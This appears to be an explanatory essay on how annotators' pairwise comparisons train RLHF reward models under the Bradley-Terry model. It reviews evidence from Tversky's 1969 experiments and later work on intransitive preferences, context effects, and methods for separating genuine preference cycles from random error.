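# Context effects and intransitivity in individual annotators' pairwise comparisons

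## How one annotator's choices become a reward, and what that assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. An annotator, usually a paid worker, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these pairwise comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single score. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

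The statistics behind the reward model treat each choice as a noisy measure of how good the annotator finds each response, and assume that this judgment is stable. Psychologists have had reason to doubt this since 1969, when Amos Tversky reported that some people chose gamble A over B, B over C, and C over A. Later experiments found that people also change their choice between two options when a third is added, when the options swap places, or when the question is reworded. If annotators do the same, part of what a reward model learns is an artefact of how the task was presented.

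### Human comparisons in 2026

People are no longer the only source of feedback. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) distinguishes RLHF from reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the preference labels, and from verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result. A program can check a sum or test code, but it can't settle which of two poems is better or which explanation is clearer. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on the subject, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer.

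Even there, many new teams skip human data because of the cost and trouble. A small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Large developers still pay for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, mentions workers on data platforms who help improve the company's models through "preference selection". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes the broader claim that most providers depend heavily on RLHF, though it also criticizes how little they disclose. It seems safer to accept Lambert's view that nobody outside these companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models.

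The problem remains when a language model replaces the annotator, because developers usually still provide an instruction, a prompt and two responses, and ask for one verdict. The same formula then turns the verdicts into scores.

### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians with the same title as the textbook, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the output of several language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answers only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The annotator prefers GPT-4's response.

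Each comparison enters the training data as a row containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, but most of that information is lost. In Anthropic's early work, annotators answered on an eight-point scale, and the researchers reduced each answer to a binary label. A scale with an even number of points has no middle, so an annotator who sees no difference between the responses still has to pick one. The row therefore has the same form whether the annotator found the responses nearly equal in quality or one clearly better.

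The reward model is typically a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It scores each response separately, given the prompt. To connect the scores with the annotator's choice, developers use a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives as the common model for preference data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the responses A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), the chance that the annotator chooses A is

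P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives GPT-4's response a score of 1.5 and the other response 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the annotator will choose GPT-4's response is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can only identify differences between scores.

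Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

which is 0.31 if the annotator chose GPT-4's response and 1.31 if the annotator chose "Jacob Zuma". Each training step pushes the two scores apart, in the direction of the choice, with a force proportional to 1 − P. That is 0.27 for the expected choice and 0.73 for the surprising one, so a single surprising label pulls nearly three times as hard.

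After that, the annotator is no longer involved. The developer trains the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Liu and colleagues warn that this training can concentrate on responses whose scores are mistakenly high. An error in the scores can therefore matter more than its average size suggests.

### What the formula takes for granted

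*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity and the absence of annotator effects among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, and notes that practice often violates the model's assumptions. Lambert traces the single score back to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey a few axioms. He claims that essentially none of the axioms is true in RLHF. That claim comes from a lecture slide, though, and the evidence varies a good deal from one assumption to the next. Three of the assumptions matter most for a single annotator.

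The Bradley-Terry model assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that an annotator who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A set of choices that violates this, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, is called a cycle. The model rules out cycles in the underlying preferences because it derives them from numerical scores. It also implies a stronger condition, which *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistics, calls strong stochastic transitivity. If the annotator chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, the chance of choosing A over C must be at least as high as the higher of those two chances. For example, if A scores one point more than B and B scores one point more than C, the probability is 0.73 for A over B, 0.73 for B over C and 0.88 for A over C.

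If an annotator really does prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and each pair is compared once, the best-fitting scores for the three responses are equal. Equal scores imply a 50% chance of either response winning each comparison, even though the annotator had a definite preference in all three. Some newer reward models drop the single score so that they can represent cycles. According to the 2012 review, cycles can be expected when the objects have several aspects and different aspects prevail in different comparisons. An annotator might go by accuracy where two responses clearly differ in it and by brevity where they don't, which is close to the rule that psychologists call a lexicographic semiorder. Responses to a prompt have many aspects, so such cycles are plausible.

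**Independence of irrelevant alternatives** is the assumption that the probability of choosing response A divided by the probability of choosing response B is the same in every set of options that contains both. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can lead to odd predictions, using "dog", "cat" and "feline" as three guesses at someone's favourite pet. If people are evenly split between dogs and cats, "dog" and "cat" each get half the choices when they are the only options. When "feline" is added, a model with equal scores gives each word a third, even though "feline" is just another word for "cat". A sensible prediction would be a half for "dog" and a quarter for each of the others.

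Xu and colleagues then tested the problem in a training run. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators, choosing a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. When each training query offered one answer from each model, the resulting reward model picked the preferred answer in around 70% of test pairs. When each query offered one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%. This happened because the three similar answers split the 70%, getting roughly 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer kept its 30%. A formula that assumes independence can fit those shares only by giving GPT-3.5 the higher score.

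This failure was shown on one prompt with simulated annotators. It comes from pooling annotators who want a concise answer with others who want an informative one, and it doesn't require any annotator's preferences to change. The psychologists make a different claim, that a third option can change one person's choice between the other two. Xu and colleagues also say that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual method, which trains on pairs.

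But annotators have not always compared just two responses at a time. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, Lambert writes in the textbook that annotators ranked four to nine responses at once, and each ranking became 6 to 36 comparisons. Training treated each comparison as though the annotator had seen only those two responses.

The Bradley-Terry model in its usual form includes only a prompt and two responses. It has no term for which response was on the left, which came first, or the wording of the instructions, so it cannot represent context effects, which are changes in choice caused by anything other than the two responses.

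In the Oppenheimer experiment, the simulated annotator mostly chose GPT-3.5's answer when the instruction mentioned looking for a concise answer, and GPT-4's when it mentioned trying to learn more. The two instructions are different questions, so it is reasonable for the choices to differ. The assumption is about wordings that are meant to be equivalent. Lambert describes the effect of small interface changes as not well studied.

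### Random error and systematic effects

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator can give different answers to the same comparison. When two scores differ by 1, the less likely choice has a 27% probability. For the three responses above, spaced one point apart, an annotator who fits the model perfectly would still produce a cycle in about one triad in eight by chance, so a cycle in the answers doesn't by itself show that the annotator's preferences are cyclic.

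Asking an annotator the same question several times and taking the majority answer reduces random error. Suppose the error rate e, the chance that a single answer differs from the annotator's own underlying preference, is 0.2. If the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong 10% of the time, the majority of five 6%, and the majority of nine 2%. If the annotator remembers the first answer and repeats it, the errors are not independent and the extra answers add no information.

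A systematic effect does not shrink in this way. Imagine an annotator with a position effect, who finds two responses equally good but chooses the one on the left 60% of the time. If the same response is always on the left, a thousand labels will put its share near 60%, and the reward model will fit a score difference of about 0.4 where the annotator sees none. More labels would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. Swapping the sides at random would cancel the position effect on average, but would not remove a bias caused by the text itself. Lambert gives the example of prefix bias, where the opening of a response influences the choice disproportionately, and says such biases pass easily from the data to the final model.

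Liu and colleagues describe a standard statistical correction for unreliable annotators, which multiplies the score difference by a number β for each annotator. A low β moves all of that annotator's probabilities towards one half, which captures carelessness fairly well. But β cannot represent a bias towards the left-hand response, and no positive value of β can turn a ranking into a cycle. In the basic version, β is also the same for every prompt, although the survey notes that a person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others.

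### A majority can cycle when no annotator does

Disagreement between annotators can look just like inconsistency within one. The standard illustration is the Condorcet paradox, which Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, apply to reward models. Three annotators each have a perfectly consistent ranking of the same three responses:

| Annotator | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
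|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Second | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Third | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A | B | C |

Two out of three annotators prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce these majorities, since they would have to satisfy s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A).

Pooled labels can form a cycle even without a vote. According to Xiao and colleagues, each comparison usually gets a label from at most one annotator. If one annotator prefers A to B, a second prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, the dataset contains a cycle even though all three answered honestly and have consistent preferences. Counting cycles in pooled data therefore doesn't measure human irrationality.

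Xiao and colleagues also prove a result that makes cycles of either kind less worrying. With a single binary label for each pair, and under assumptions they consider realistic, the reward model still gives the top score to a response that beats every other one, if there is such a response. A cycle among lower-ranked responses therefore need not change which response scores highest, but the result doesn't apply when the cycle includes the best responses, because then no response beats all the others.

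### Why the data seldom show an individual's cycles

A researcher can detect a cycle in one annotator's choices only if that annotator has compared all three pairs of a triad for the same prompt. Ordinary data collection almost never produces such comparisons, because the typical query shows only two responses to a prompt, which make one pair. When annotators see more responses, they often rank them, as they did for InstructGPT, and a ranking can't contain a cycle however the annotator arrived at it. Ratings can't contain one either. To build pairs for UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, developers match the highest-rated response with a lower-rated one, so the pairs are transitive by construction.

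Telling a cycle from a slip requires showing the same annotator the same pair twice, which is also rare. Developers seldom report even whether two annotators agree with each other, which is easier to check. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections gave no figure for this agreement. Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Most of these datasets would look the same whether or not annotators were consistent, so the lack of reported cycles is weak evidence that they are.

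## Tversky's 1969 experiment: choices that run in a circle

Annotation data usually lack one person's repeated choices over every pair in a small set, but a laboratory experiment can collect them. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) reports two such experiments, with many repetitions of each pair. At least seven earlier studies had looked for cycles in people's preferences without finding a significant one. Tversky suspected that they had failed partly because nobody had designed the options to produce cycles. He wanted to find out whether he could cause cycles reliably and under what conditions, not how common they are.

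### Five gambles, twenty times each

The first experiment used five gambles. Each paid a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing. A gamble's expected value is the probability times the prize, which is the average amount won per play over many plays.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
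| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

With each step from a to e, the prize falls by 25 cents and the chance of winning rises by 1/24, or about four percentage points. The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. It is easy to see that $5.00 is more than $4.75, but hard to tell 7/24 of a disc from 8/24. Tversky expected some people to disregard this small difference and take the larger prize. He expected the same people to choose e over a for its better chance of winning, since those two discs plainly differ.

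In a preliminary session, eighteen Harvard undergraduates chose three times between each pair of neighbours and between a and e. Tversky kept the eight who usually took the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and usually chose e over a.

These eight students came back once a week for five weeks. At each session, each compared every pair of the five gambles four times, which made 20 choices per pair over the five weeks. Comparisons of unrelated gambles came in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. The order of the pairs and the side on which each gamble appeared were random. At the end of each session, the student played one of the chosen gambles for real money.

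The table gives the share of the 20 choices in which each student took the first gamble named. The last column concerns weak stochastic transitivity, a looser condition than the strong version. It requires only that someone who chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time also chooses A over C at least half the time. A small p-value means that random variation alone would seldom produce violations as large as the student's.

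| Student | a over b | b over c | c over d | d over e | a over e | Test of transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 15% | p < 0.01 |
| 2 | 40% | 70% | 75% | 75% | 25% | p < 0.05 |
| 3 | 75% | 80% | 95% | 100% | 25% | p < 0.05 |
| 4 | 50% | 65% | 70% | 85% | 5% | p < 0.01 |
| 5 | 75% | 80% | 65% | 70% | 60% | p < 0.10 |
| 6 | 100% | 80% | 90% | 75% | 20% | p < 0.01 |
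| 7 | 45% | 60% | 50% | 70% | 60% | p < 0.75 |
| 8 | 60% | 65% | 60% | 40% | 85% | no violation |

Student 1 preferred a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to e, but also preferred e to a. The Bradley-Terry model cannot closely fit these choices. Scores that fit the four neighbouring pairs would put a about six points above e, which implies a 99.7% chance of choosing a over e, but the student chose a only three times out of 20.

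Five of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity by a statistically significant margin. Student 5's violation fell just short of significance. This student's cycle shows up in other pairs, where the student usually chose d over a and e over b. Tversky counted only students 7 and 8 as transitive. He pointed out that the violations all ran in the direction he had predicted, whereas random errors should have produced cycles in both directions equally often.

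### The lexicographic semiorder

The rule that Tversky had in mind when he built the gambles is the lexicographic semiorder. It has two steps:

1. Compare the options on the more important attribute. If they differ by more than some threshold, choose the one that is better on that attribute and stop.
2. Otherwise treat them as equal on that attribute and choose the one that is better on the second.

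For the gambles, the first attribute is the chance of winning and the second is the prize. Suppose a student's threshold is 2/24. Gambles one or two steps apart differ in the chance of winning by 1/24 or 2/24, which is not more than the threshold, so the student chooses the one with the larger prize, which is the one earlier in the alphabet. Gambles three or four steps apart differ by 3/24 or 4/24, so the student chooses the one with the better chance of winning, which is the later one. Three of the gambles are enough for a cycle, because the student chooses a over c, c over e, and e over a.

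Student 1's majority choices match this threshold in all ten pairs. Student 6's match a threshold of 3/24 in all ten. Student 4's match a threshold of 1/24 in nine pairs, and the student's choices split evenly in the tenth. In an interview afterwards, student 4 described almost exactly this rule of taking the higher prize when the gambles are close and the higher probability when they are far apart. When Tversky asked whether this might lead to intransitive preferences, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

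The rule is reasonable at any single step, because it makes sense not to base a choice on a tiny difference in an attribute that people can't measure precisely. But small differences add up. Tversky gives the example of a man who sets out to buy the simplest model of a car for $2,089. He adds power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each costs little compared with the car. He ends up with a car at $2,593 and realizes he would rather have the simple one.

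### Choosing between applicants

The second experiment is closer to annotation because participants judged quality rather than choosing between bets. Tversky showed 36 undergraduates pairs of imaginary college applicants and asked which they would admit. Each profile listed the applicant's percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Applicants who ranked higher on intellectual ability ranked lower on the other two. Tversky told the students that intellectual ability was the most important factor, but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable.

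In a preliminary session, 15 of the 36 students showed the expected pattern, mostly choosing by the other two attributes when applicants were close in ability and by ability when they were not. Tversky estimated from each student's answers how large a difference in ability the student would disregard. He then assigned the student one of four new sets of five applicants, in which applicants adjacent in ability differed by less than this threshold and the highest and lowest differed by more. The steps between adjacent applicants ranged from 3 percentile points in one set to 12 in another.

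About two weeks later, the students compared every pair in their set three times. They chose the less able applicant in 140 of 180 choices between neighbours, but in only 2 of 45 between the two extremes. Cycles made up 30.7% of the triples. Tversky expected 19.9% from transitive preferences with random variation and 30.2% from the lexicographic semiorder. Even in this selected group, one student chose the more able applicant every time and so produced no cycles.

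None of the fifteen had noticed anything odd. A few firmly denied that their choices could be intransitive and asked to see the record. One who saw it said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." After hearing the rule explained, however, the same participant called it reasonable and admitted to having probably used it before. Annotators whose choices run in a circle are therefore unlikely to notice or report it.

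### When comparing attribute by attribute gives a consistent ranking

The lexicographic semiorder is an extreme case, because people who follow it ignore some of the information. Tversky showed that cycles can also arise when people take every attribute into account. He contrasted two ways of choosing between options x and y.

In the additive model, a person first adds up the merits of each option separately,

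u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

and then picks the option with the higher total. Here x₁ is the option's level on the first attribute and u₁ is how much the person values that level. Choices based on such totals are always transitive, just like choices based on a reward model's scores.

In the additive difference model, the person compares the options on one attribute at a time and then adds up the advantages and disadvantages. The person chooses x over y if

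φ₁[u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)] + … + φₙ[uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)] > 0

Each function φ converts a difference on one attribute into a weight in the decision. The weight increases with the difference, and an advantage for x counts exactly as much in its favor as an equal disadvantage would count against it.

Whether this leads to cycles depends on the shape of the functions. If each φ only multiplies the difference by a constant, the sum is just the total for x minus the total for y, and the two models agree. If a function curves, a large difference may count for more than the small differences that make it up. Take the five gambles again, and suppose that an advantage of n steps in the chance of winning counts n², while an advantage of n steps in the prize counts 2.5n. The results are:

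| Steps apart | Weight of the better chance | Weight of the larger prize | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | larger prize |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | larger prize |
| 3 | 9 | 7.5 | better chance |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | better chance |

These are the same ten choices as student 1's, but this time the person has weighed both attributes in every comparison.

Tversky proved exactly when the additive difference model is transitive. With one attribute, it always is. With two, the functions must be the same up to a change of scale, so that φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive number t. With three or more, every function must be a straight line, which reduces the model to the additive model. Responses to a prompt usually differ in more than two respects, so an annotator who compares them attribute by attribute would have to weigh differences in strict proportion to their size to be sure of avoiding cycles. However,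 a slight departure from proportionality would cause cycles only among responses whose advantages nearly balance.

Tversky argued, without testing it, that people are more likely to form a separate total for each option when they see the options one at a time, and more likely to compare differences when they see the attributes one at a time. By that reasoning, an annotation form that asks which response is more accurate, then which is clearer, then which is more polite would encourage annotators to compare differences, which can produce cycles.

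In regret theory, which economists developed to explain choices between gambles, people also compare outcomes one by one. For each way that chance might fall, they consider what they would get from one gamble and what they would have got from the other. They give large gaps more than proportional weight, so the gap between £18 and £4 counts for more than the gaps from £18 to £8 and from £8 to £4 put together. This allows cycles in one direction but not the other. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, tested this prediction on 200 people, each of whom made all the pairwise choices in five sets of three gambles. One set consisted of a 30% chance of £18, a 60% chance of £8, and £4 for certain. In the predicted cycle, people choose the £8 gamble over the £18 one, the certain £4 over the £8 gamble, and the £18 gamble over the certain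 £4. Of the 200 participants, 98 cycled only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the opposite direction and 11 in both, while 72 never cycled.

### Lotteries built on a paradox

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, took their design from a puzzle in probability that the mathematicians Steinhaus and Trybula described in 1959. Consider three independent lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes in pounds:

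- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
- Y pays 10, 10 or 10.
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

X pays more than Y two times out of three, and Y pays more than Z equally often. But Z pays more than X five times out of nine. This happens whenever Z pays 27 (probability 1/3), and also when Z pays 5 and X pays 3 (probability 2/9). So people who always choose the lottery more likely to pay the larger amount will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Each of these choices is correct if a bonus goes to whoever holds the lottery that pays more.

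Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 students at the University of Warwick eleven sets of three lotteries. The students chose between the lotteries in each pair, then ranked all three in each set. After an unrelated task, they did both again. At the end, each student played out one choice for real money.

In the set above, 59% of the students' choice patterns were cycles, compared with 6% in a control set modelled on lotteries from older experiments. The average for the other ten sets was 26.5%, close to the 25% that would result from tossing a coin for every choice. Repetition is better evidence, because 26 of the 100 students produced the same cycle both times in the set above, and coin-tossing would lead only about three to do so.

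However, the paradox seems to explain these cycles poorly, even though it helped researchers find them, because most ran in the opposite direction to the one it implies. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, points out that all 26 of those students chose Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z, and that none repeated the cycle the paradox implies. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, accepts that the evidence is stronger for cycles in the students' direction, which regret theory predicts.

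The 59% is also a poor guide to how often people cycle in general. Butler and Pogrebna already knew that this set was especially likely to produce cycles, because 19 of 27 people had cycled on it in a pilot study. When they changed the prizes slightly, so that X paid 15, 15 or 5 and Z paid 30, 3 or 3, the rate fell to 21%.

The students' rankings often differed from their pairwise choices. Students chose Z over Y in 129 of 200 direct comparisons, but in 97 of those cases the same student put Y above Z when ranking all three lotteries. So when developers split rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, the pairs may not match the choices the annotator would have made when comparing only two responses at a time.

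### Three answers about the tides

The same could happen with model output. For example, an annotator might compare three responses to the question "Why does the sea have tides?" High tides are about 12 hours and 25 minutes apart, and the especially large spring tides come about twice a month.

| Response | Mistakes | Style |
|---|---|---|
| A | high tides 12 hours apart; spring tides once a month | short and clear |
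| B | high tides 12 hours apart | correct but wordy |
| C | none | dense, full of jargon |

The annotator cares most about accuracy but doesn't think one small mistake should decide the choice. A has one more mistake than B, and B has one more than C, so the annotator judges both pairs by style and chooses A over B and B over C. But A has two more mistakes than C, which is too many to overlook, so the annotator chooses C over A.

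A reward model trained on all three comparisons would give the responses equal scores, but the developer will usually have only some of the comparisons. With only A against B and B against C, the model will learn to put A first, although A has the most mistakes. With only B against C and C against A, it will put B first, and with only C against A and A against B, it will put C first. In each case the two labels fit a ranking, so the developer can't see the cycle. Tversky noted that a college faces the same danger if it compares applicants in pairs and keeps the winner each time, because the applicant it finally admits can depend on the order of the comparisons.

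### What ordinary annotation lacks

The rates in these experiments should not be applied to annotation, because Tversky screened his participants for the pattern he was looking for, and more than half failed to qualify in each experiment. No developer selects annotators this way. Researchers also dispute whether the cycles reflected real preferences or noise, and Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, note that recent attempts to replicate the study did not reproduce Tversky's pattern.

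The options were also unusual. Tversky arranged them in small, even steps, with one attribute improving as another got worse, and the result depended on the size of the steps. He gave 36 new students a single session with the original gambles and two variants, and counted how many passed the screening test on each. Thirteen passed on the original set, six when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and eight when he cut the steps in the prize from 25 cents to 10. Responses sampled from a language model don't form such a series. They differ in many ways at once, and often one is better in every way that matters to the annotator, who then has no conflict to resolve with a threshold.

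Annotation guidelines, by contrast, could encourage the threshold rule. Tversky came close to recommending it when he told students that ability mattered most but that the scores were not fully reliable. A guideline that puts accuracy first and style second could have much the same effect on annotators who can't confidently judge small differences in accuracy.

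## Re-analysing Tversky's data: telling a real cycle from noise

Tversky's students often changed their answers when a pair of gambles came up again, so some of their cycles may have arisen by chance. A cycle is informative only if it occurs more often than errors alone would produce it.

### Cycles from errors alone

Suppose an annotator's true ranking of three responses is A, B, C. The annotator compares each pair once and errs independently, with the same error rate e on every pair. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles:

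- A over B, B over C, and C over A. This takes one error, on A against C, so its probability is (1 − e)²e.
- B over A, C over B, and A over C. This takes two errors, on the other two pairs, so its probability is e²(1 − e).

Adding them gives

P(cycle) = (1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

That is 9% when e is 0.1, 16% when e is 0.2, and 25% for an annotator who guesses every time. A raw count of cycles is therefore weak evidence that an annotator's preferences are intransitive.

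The same expression gives a rough benchmark based on how often an annotator reverses a repeated comparison. An annotator who makes a comparison twice will give different answers if exactly one is an error, which has probability 2e(1 − e). The cycle rate from errors alone should therefore be about half the reversal rate. If an annotator reverses 32% of repeated comparisons, a consistent ranking with errors would produce cycles in about 16% of triads. The actual rate is often a little lower, because A and C are further apart than the other pairs and so easier to compare.

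Errors can also produce more cycles in one direction than the other, contrary to what Tversky argued. The two directions are equally likely under the Bradley-Terry model, but not if every pair has the same error rate. If that rate is 20%, the cycle that takes one error has a probability of 12.8%, and the one that takes two has a probability of 3.2%. If most people share a ranking, their accidental cycles will mostly run the same way. This weakens the evidence for regret theory from the experiments by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, where most cycles ran in the direction the theory predicted. Sopher and Gigliotti repeated those experiments in 1993 and explained the results with transitive preferences plus errors. However, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, point out that this explanation needed some error rates above 25%.

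The classic summary of a cycle count is the coefficient of consistency, which the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed in 1940. If an annotator compares every pair among n options once, and d of the triads are cycles, then for odd n

coefficient = 1 − 24d / (n³ − n)

For even n, the n after the minus sign becomes 4n. The coefficient is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. With five options, at most five of the ten triads can be cycles. Choosing by coin toss then gives an average coefficient of 0.5.

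However, a single slip can change the number of cycles and the coefficient a lot or not at all. With five options, an annotator might follow a perfect ranking except for one reversed answer. If the reversed pair are neighbours in the ranking, there are no cycles and the coefficient stays at 1. If they are the best and worst options, there are three cycles and it falls to 0.4. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example with 102 options in which one reversed answer creates either one cycle or 100, depending on the pair.

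### One annotator with three rankings

An error rate is defined relative to a settled preference, but people also change their minds. An annotator who compares the same three responses many times might think mainly about accuracy a third of the time, clarity another third, and brevity the rest. The annotator would rank the responses A > B > C when thinking about accuracy, B > C > A for clarity, and C > A > B for brevity.

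This annotator chooses A over B when thinking about accuracy or brevity, so two times out of three. They choose B over C, and C over A, equally often. This is the Condorcet paradox again, with one person's changing criteria in place of three annotators. Asking more often and taking the majority answer only makes the cycle more certain.

These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, the condition Tversky tested, because the annotator usually chooses A over B and B over C but chooses A over C only a third of the time. The violation occurs even though the annotator had a transitive ranking at every moment. We would expect weak stochastic transitivity if the annotator had a single fixed ranking and error rates below one half, so a violation is evidence against that combination, not against transitivity itself.

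Regenwetter and colleagues prefer a condition called the triangle inequality. Any ranking of three responses agrees with at least one of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", and with at most two. If someone switches between rankings, in whatever proportions, the three probabilities must therefore satisfy

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

For the annotator with three criteria, the sum is exactly 2, so the inequality holds. The inequality can also fail when weak stochastic transitivity holds. If someone chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. No mixture of rankings can produce those choices, because it would have to put A above C at least 80% of the time.

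Still, errors can also violate the triangle inequality. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, give the example of a person who always ranks A above B above C but errs 5% of the time on A against B and on B against C, and 25% of the time on A against C. The sum is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15, which exceeds the limit of 2. Real cycles can also satisfy the inequality. Someone who has a cyclic preference half the time and its reverse the other half will choose each option in a pair 50% of the time, which gives a sum of 1.5.

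It makes little difference to a reward model whether an annotator has a cyclic preference or switches between rankings, since one score per response can't reproduce the choices either way. But the distinction affects what a developer should do, because an annotator who switches criteria might stop if the instructions specified one.

### Tversky's eight students, and eighteen more

In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong reference distribution for his test statistic, because the usual one doesn't apply to a hypothesis made up of inequalities. With a corrected test, only one of his five significant violations remained. Few people noticed the correction. Regenwetter and colleagues found fewer than 25 citations of it in the previous 20 years, compared with over 600 of Tversky's paper. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) argue in *Violations of transitive preference*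 that the correction was too cautious. Using more accurate methods, they found three significant violations.

Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the triangle inequality on the same data. Six of the eight students had choice frequencies outside its limits, but only student 3's violation was clearly larger than chance would explain (p = 0.01). Student 6's was borderline (p = 0.05). Even student 1, whose choices closely fit the lexicographic semiorder, passed the test. This student chose gamble a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60%, and e over a 85%. These proportions add up to 2.15, which is above the limit of 2, but with only 20 choices per pair, an excess of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.34 for all the triads together).

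They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles. The first set was Tversky's, with the prizes raised to between $22.40 and $28 to allow for inflation. The gambles in the second set all had the same expected value, which should make the choice harder, and the third set offered prizes such as gift certificates for about 40 movie rentals. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in each set. Only one student violated the triangle inequality significantly, on both sets of cash gambles. That makes two significant results in 54 tests, about what chance would produce.

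Cycle counts can be misleading, as this experiment shows. On Tversky's gambles, the student with the significant violation had cycles in 29 of 200 triads. Twelve sets of choices that passed the test had more cycles, and one had 55, slightly more than the 50 expected from tossing a coin.

These results show that switching between rankings could explain nearly all the choices, but don't prove that it does. The explanation is flexible because it allows the students to have used any mix of the 120 possible rankings of the five gambles. In simulations, the test detected 76.6% of violations, but Regenwetter and colleagues drew these violations at random from everything outside the limits. Many were probably extreme, and the test would miss mild cycles more often.

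### Separating errors from changed preferences

Birnbaum's true-and-error model uses repeated questions to estimate the error rate directly. It assumes that a person's true preference stays the same within a session, so if someone gives two different answers to the same question, one of them is an error. True preferences can vary from person to person, and some can be cyclic.

Let p be the share of people who truly prefer A to B. If everyone makes the comparison twice,

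P(two different answers) = 2e(1 − e)

P(A both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

If 32% of people change their answer, the error rate e must be 0.2. If 34% also choose A both times, then p, the share who truly prefer A, is 0.5. If only 4% do, p is zero, because errors alone would produce that 4%.

The same reasoning applies to cycles. When e is 0.2, someone whose true ranking is A, B, C has a 12.8% chance of producing the more likely of the two possible cycles once and a 1.6% chance of producing it twice. Someone who really has that cyclic preference has a 51% chance of producing it once and a 26% chance of producing it twice. A repeated cycle is therefore much stronger evidence of a real cyclic preference than a single one, with a likelihood ratio of 16 instead of 4.

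Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, applied the model to Tversky's gambles. They gave 417 students the original prizes and another 327 students prizes 100 times as large, with the chance of winning written as a number. Every student saw each pair twice, with the positions swapped. On the triad a, c and e, only five of the 417 repeated the cycle that Tversky predicted, and five repeated the opposite one. With the larger prizes, one student repeated the predicted cycle and one repeated the opposite. Using the model, they estimated that about 5% of the first group and 1% of the second had truly cyclic preferences.

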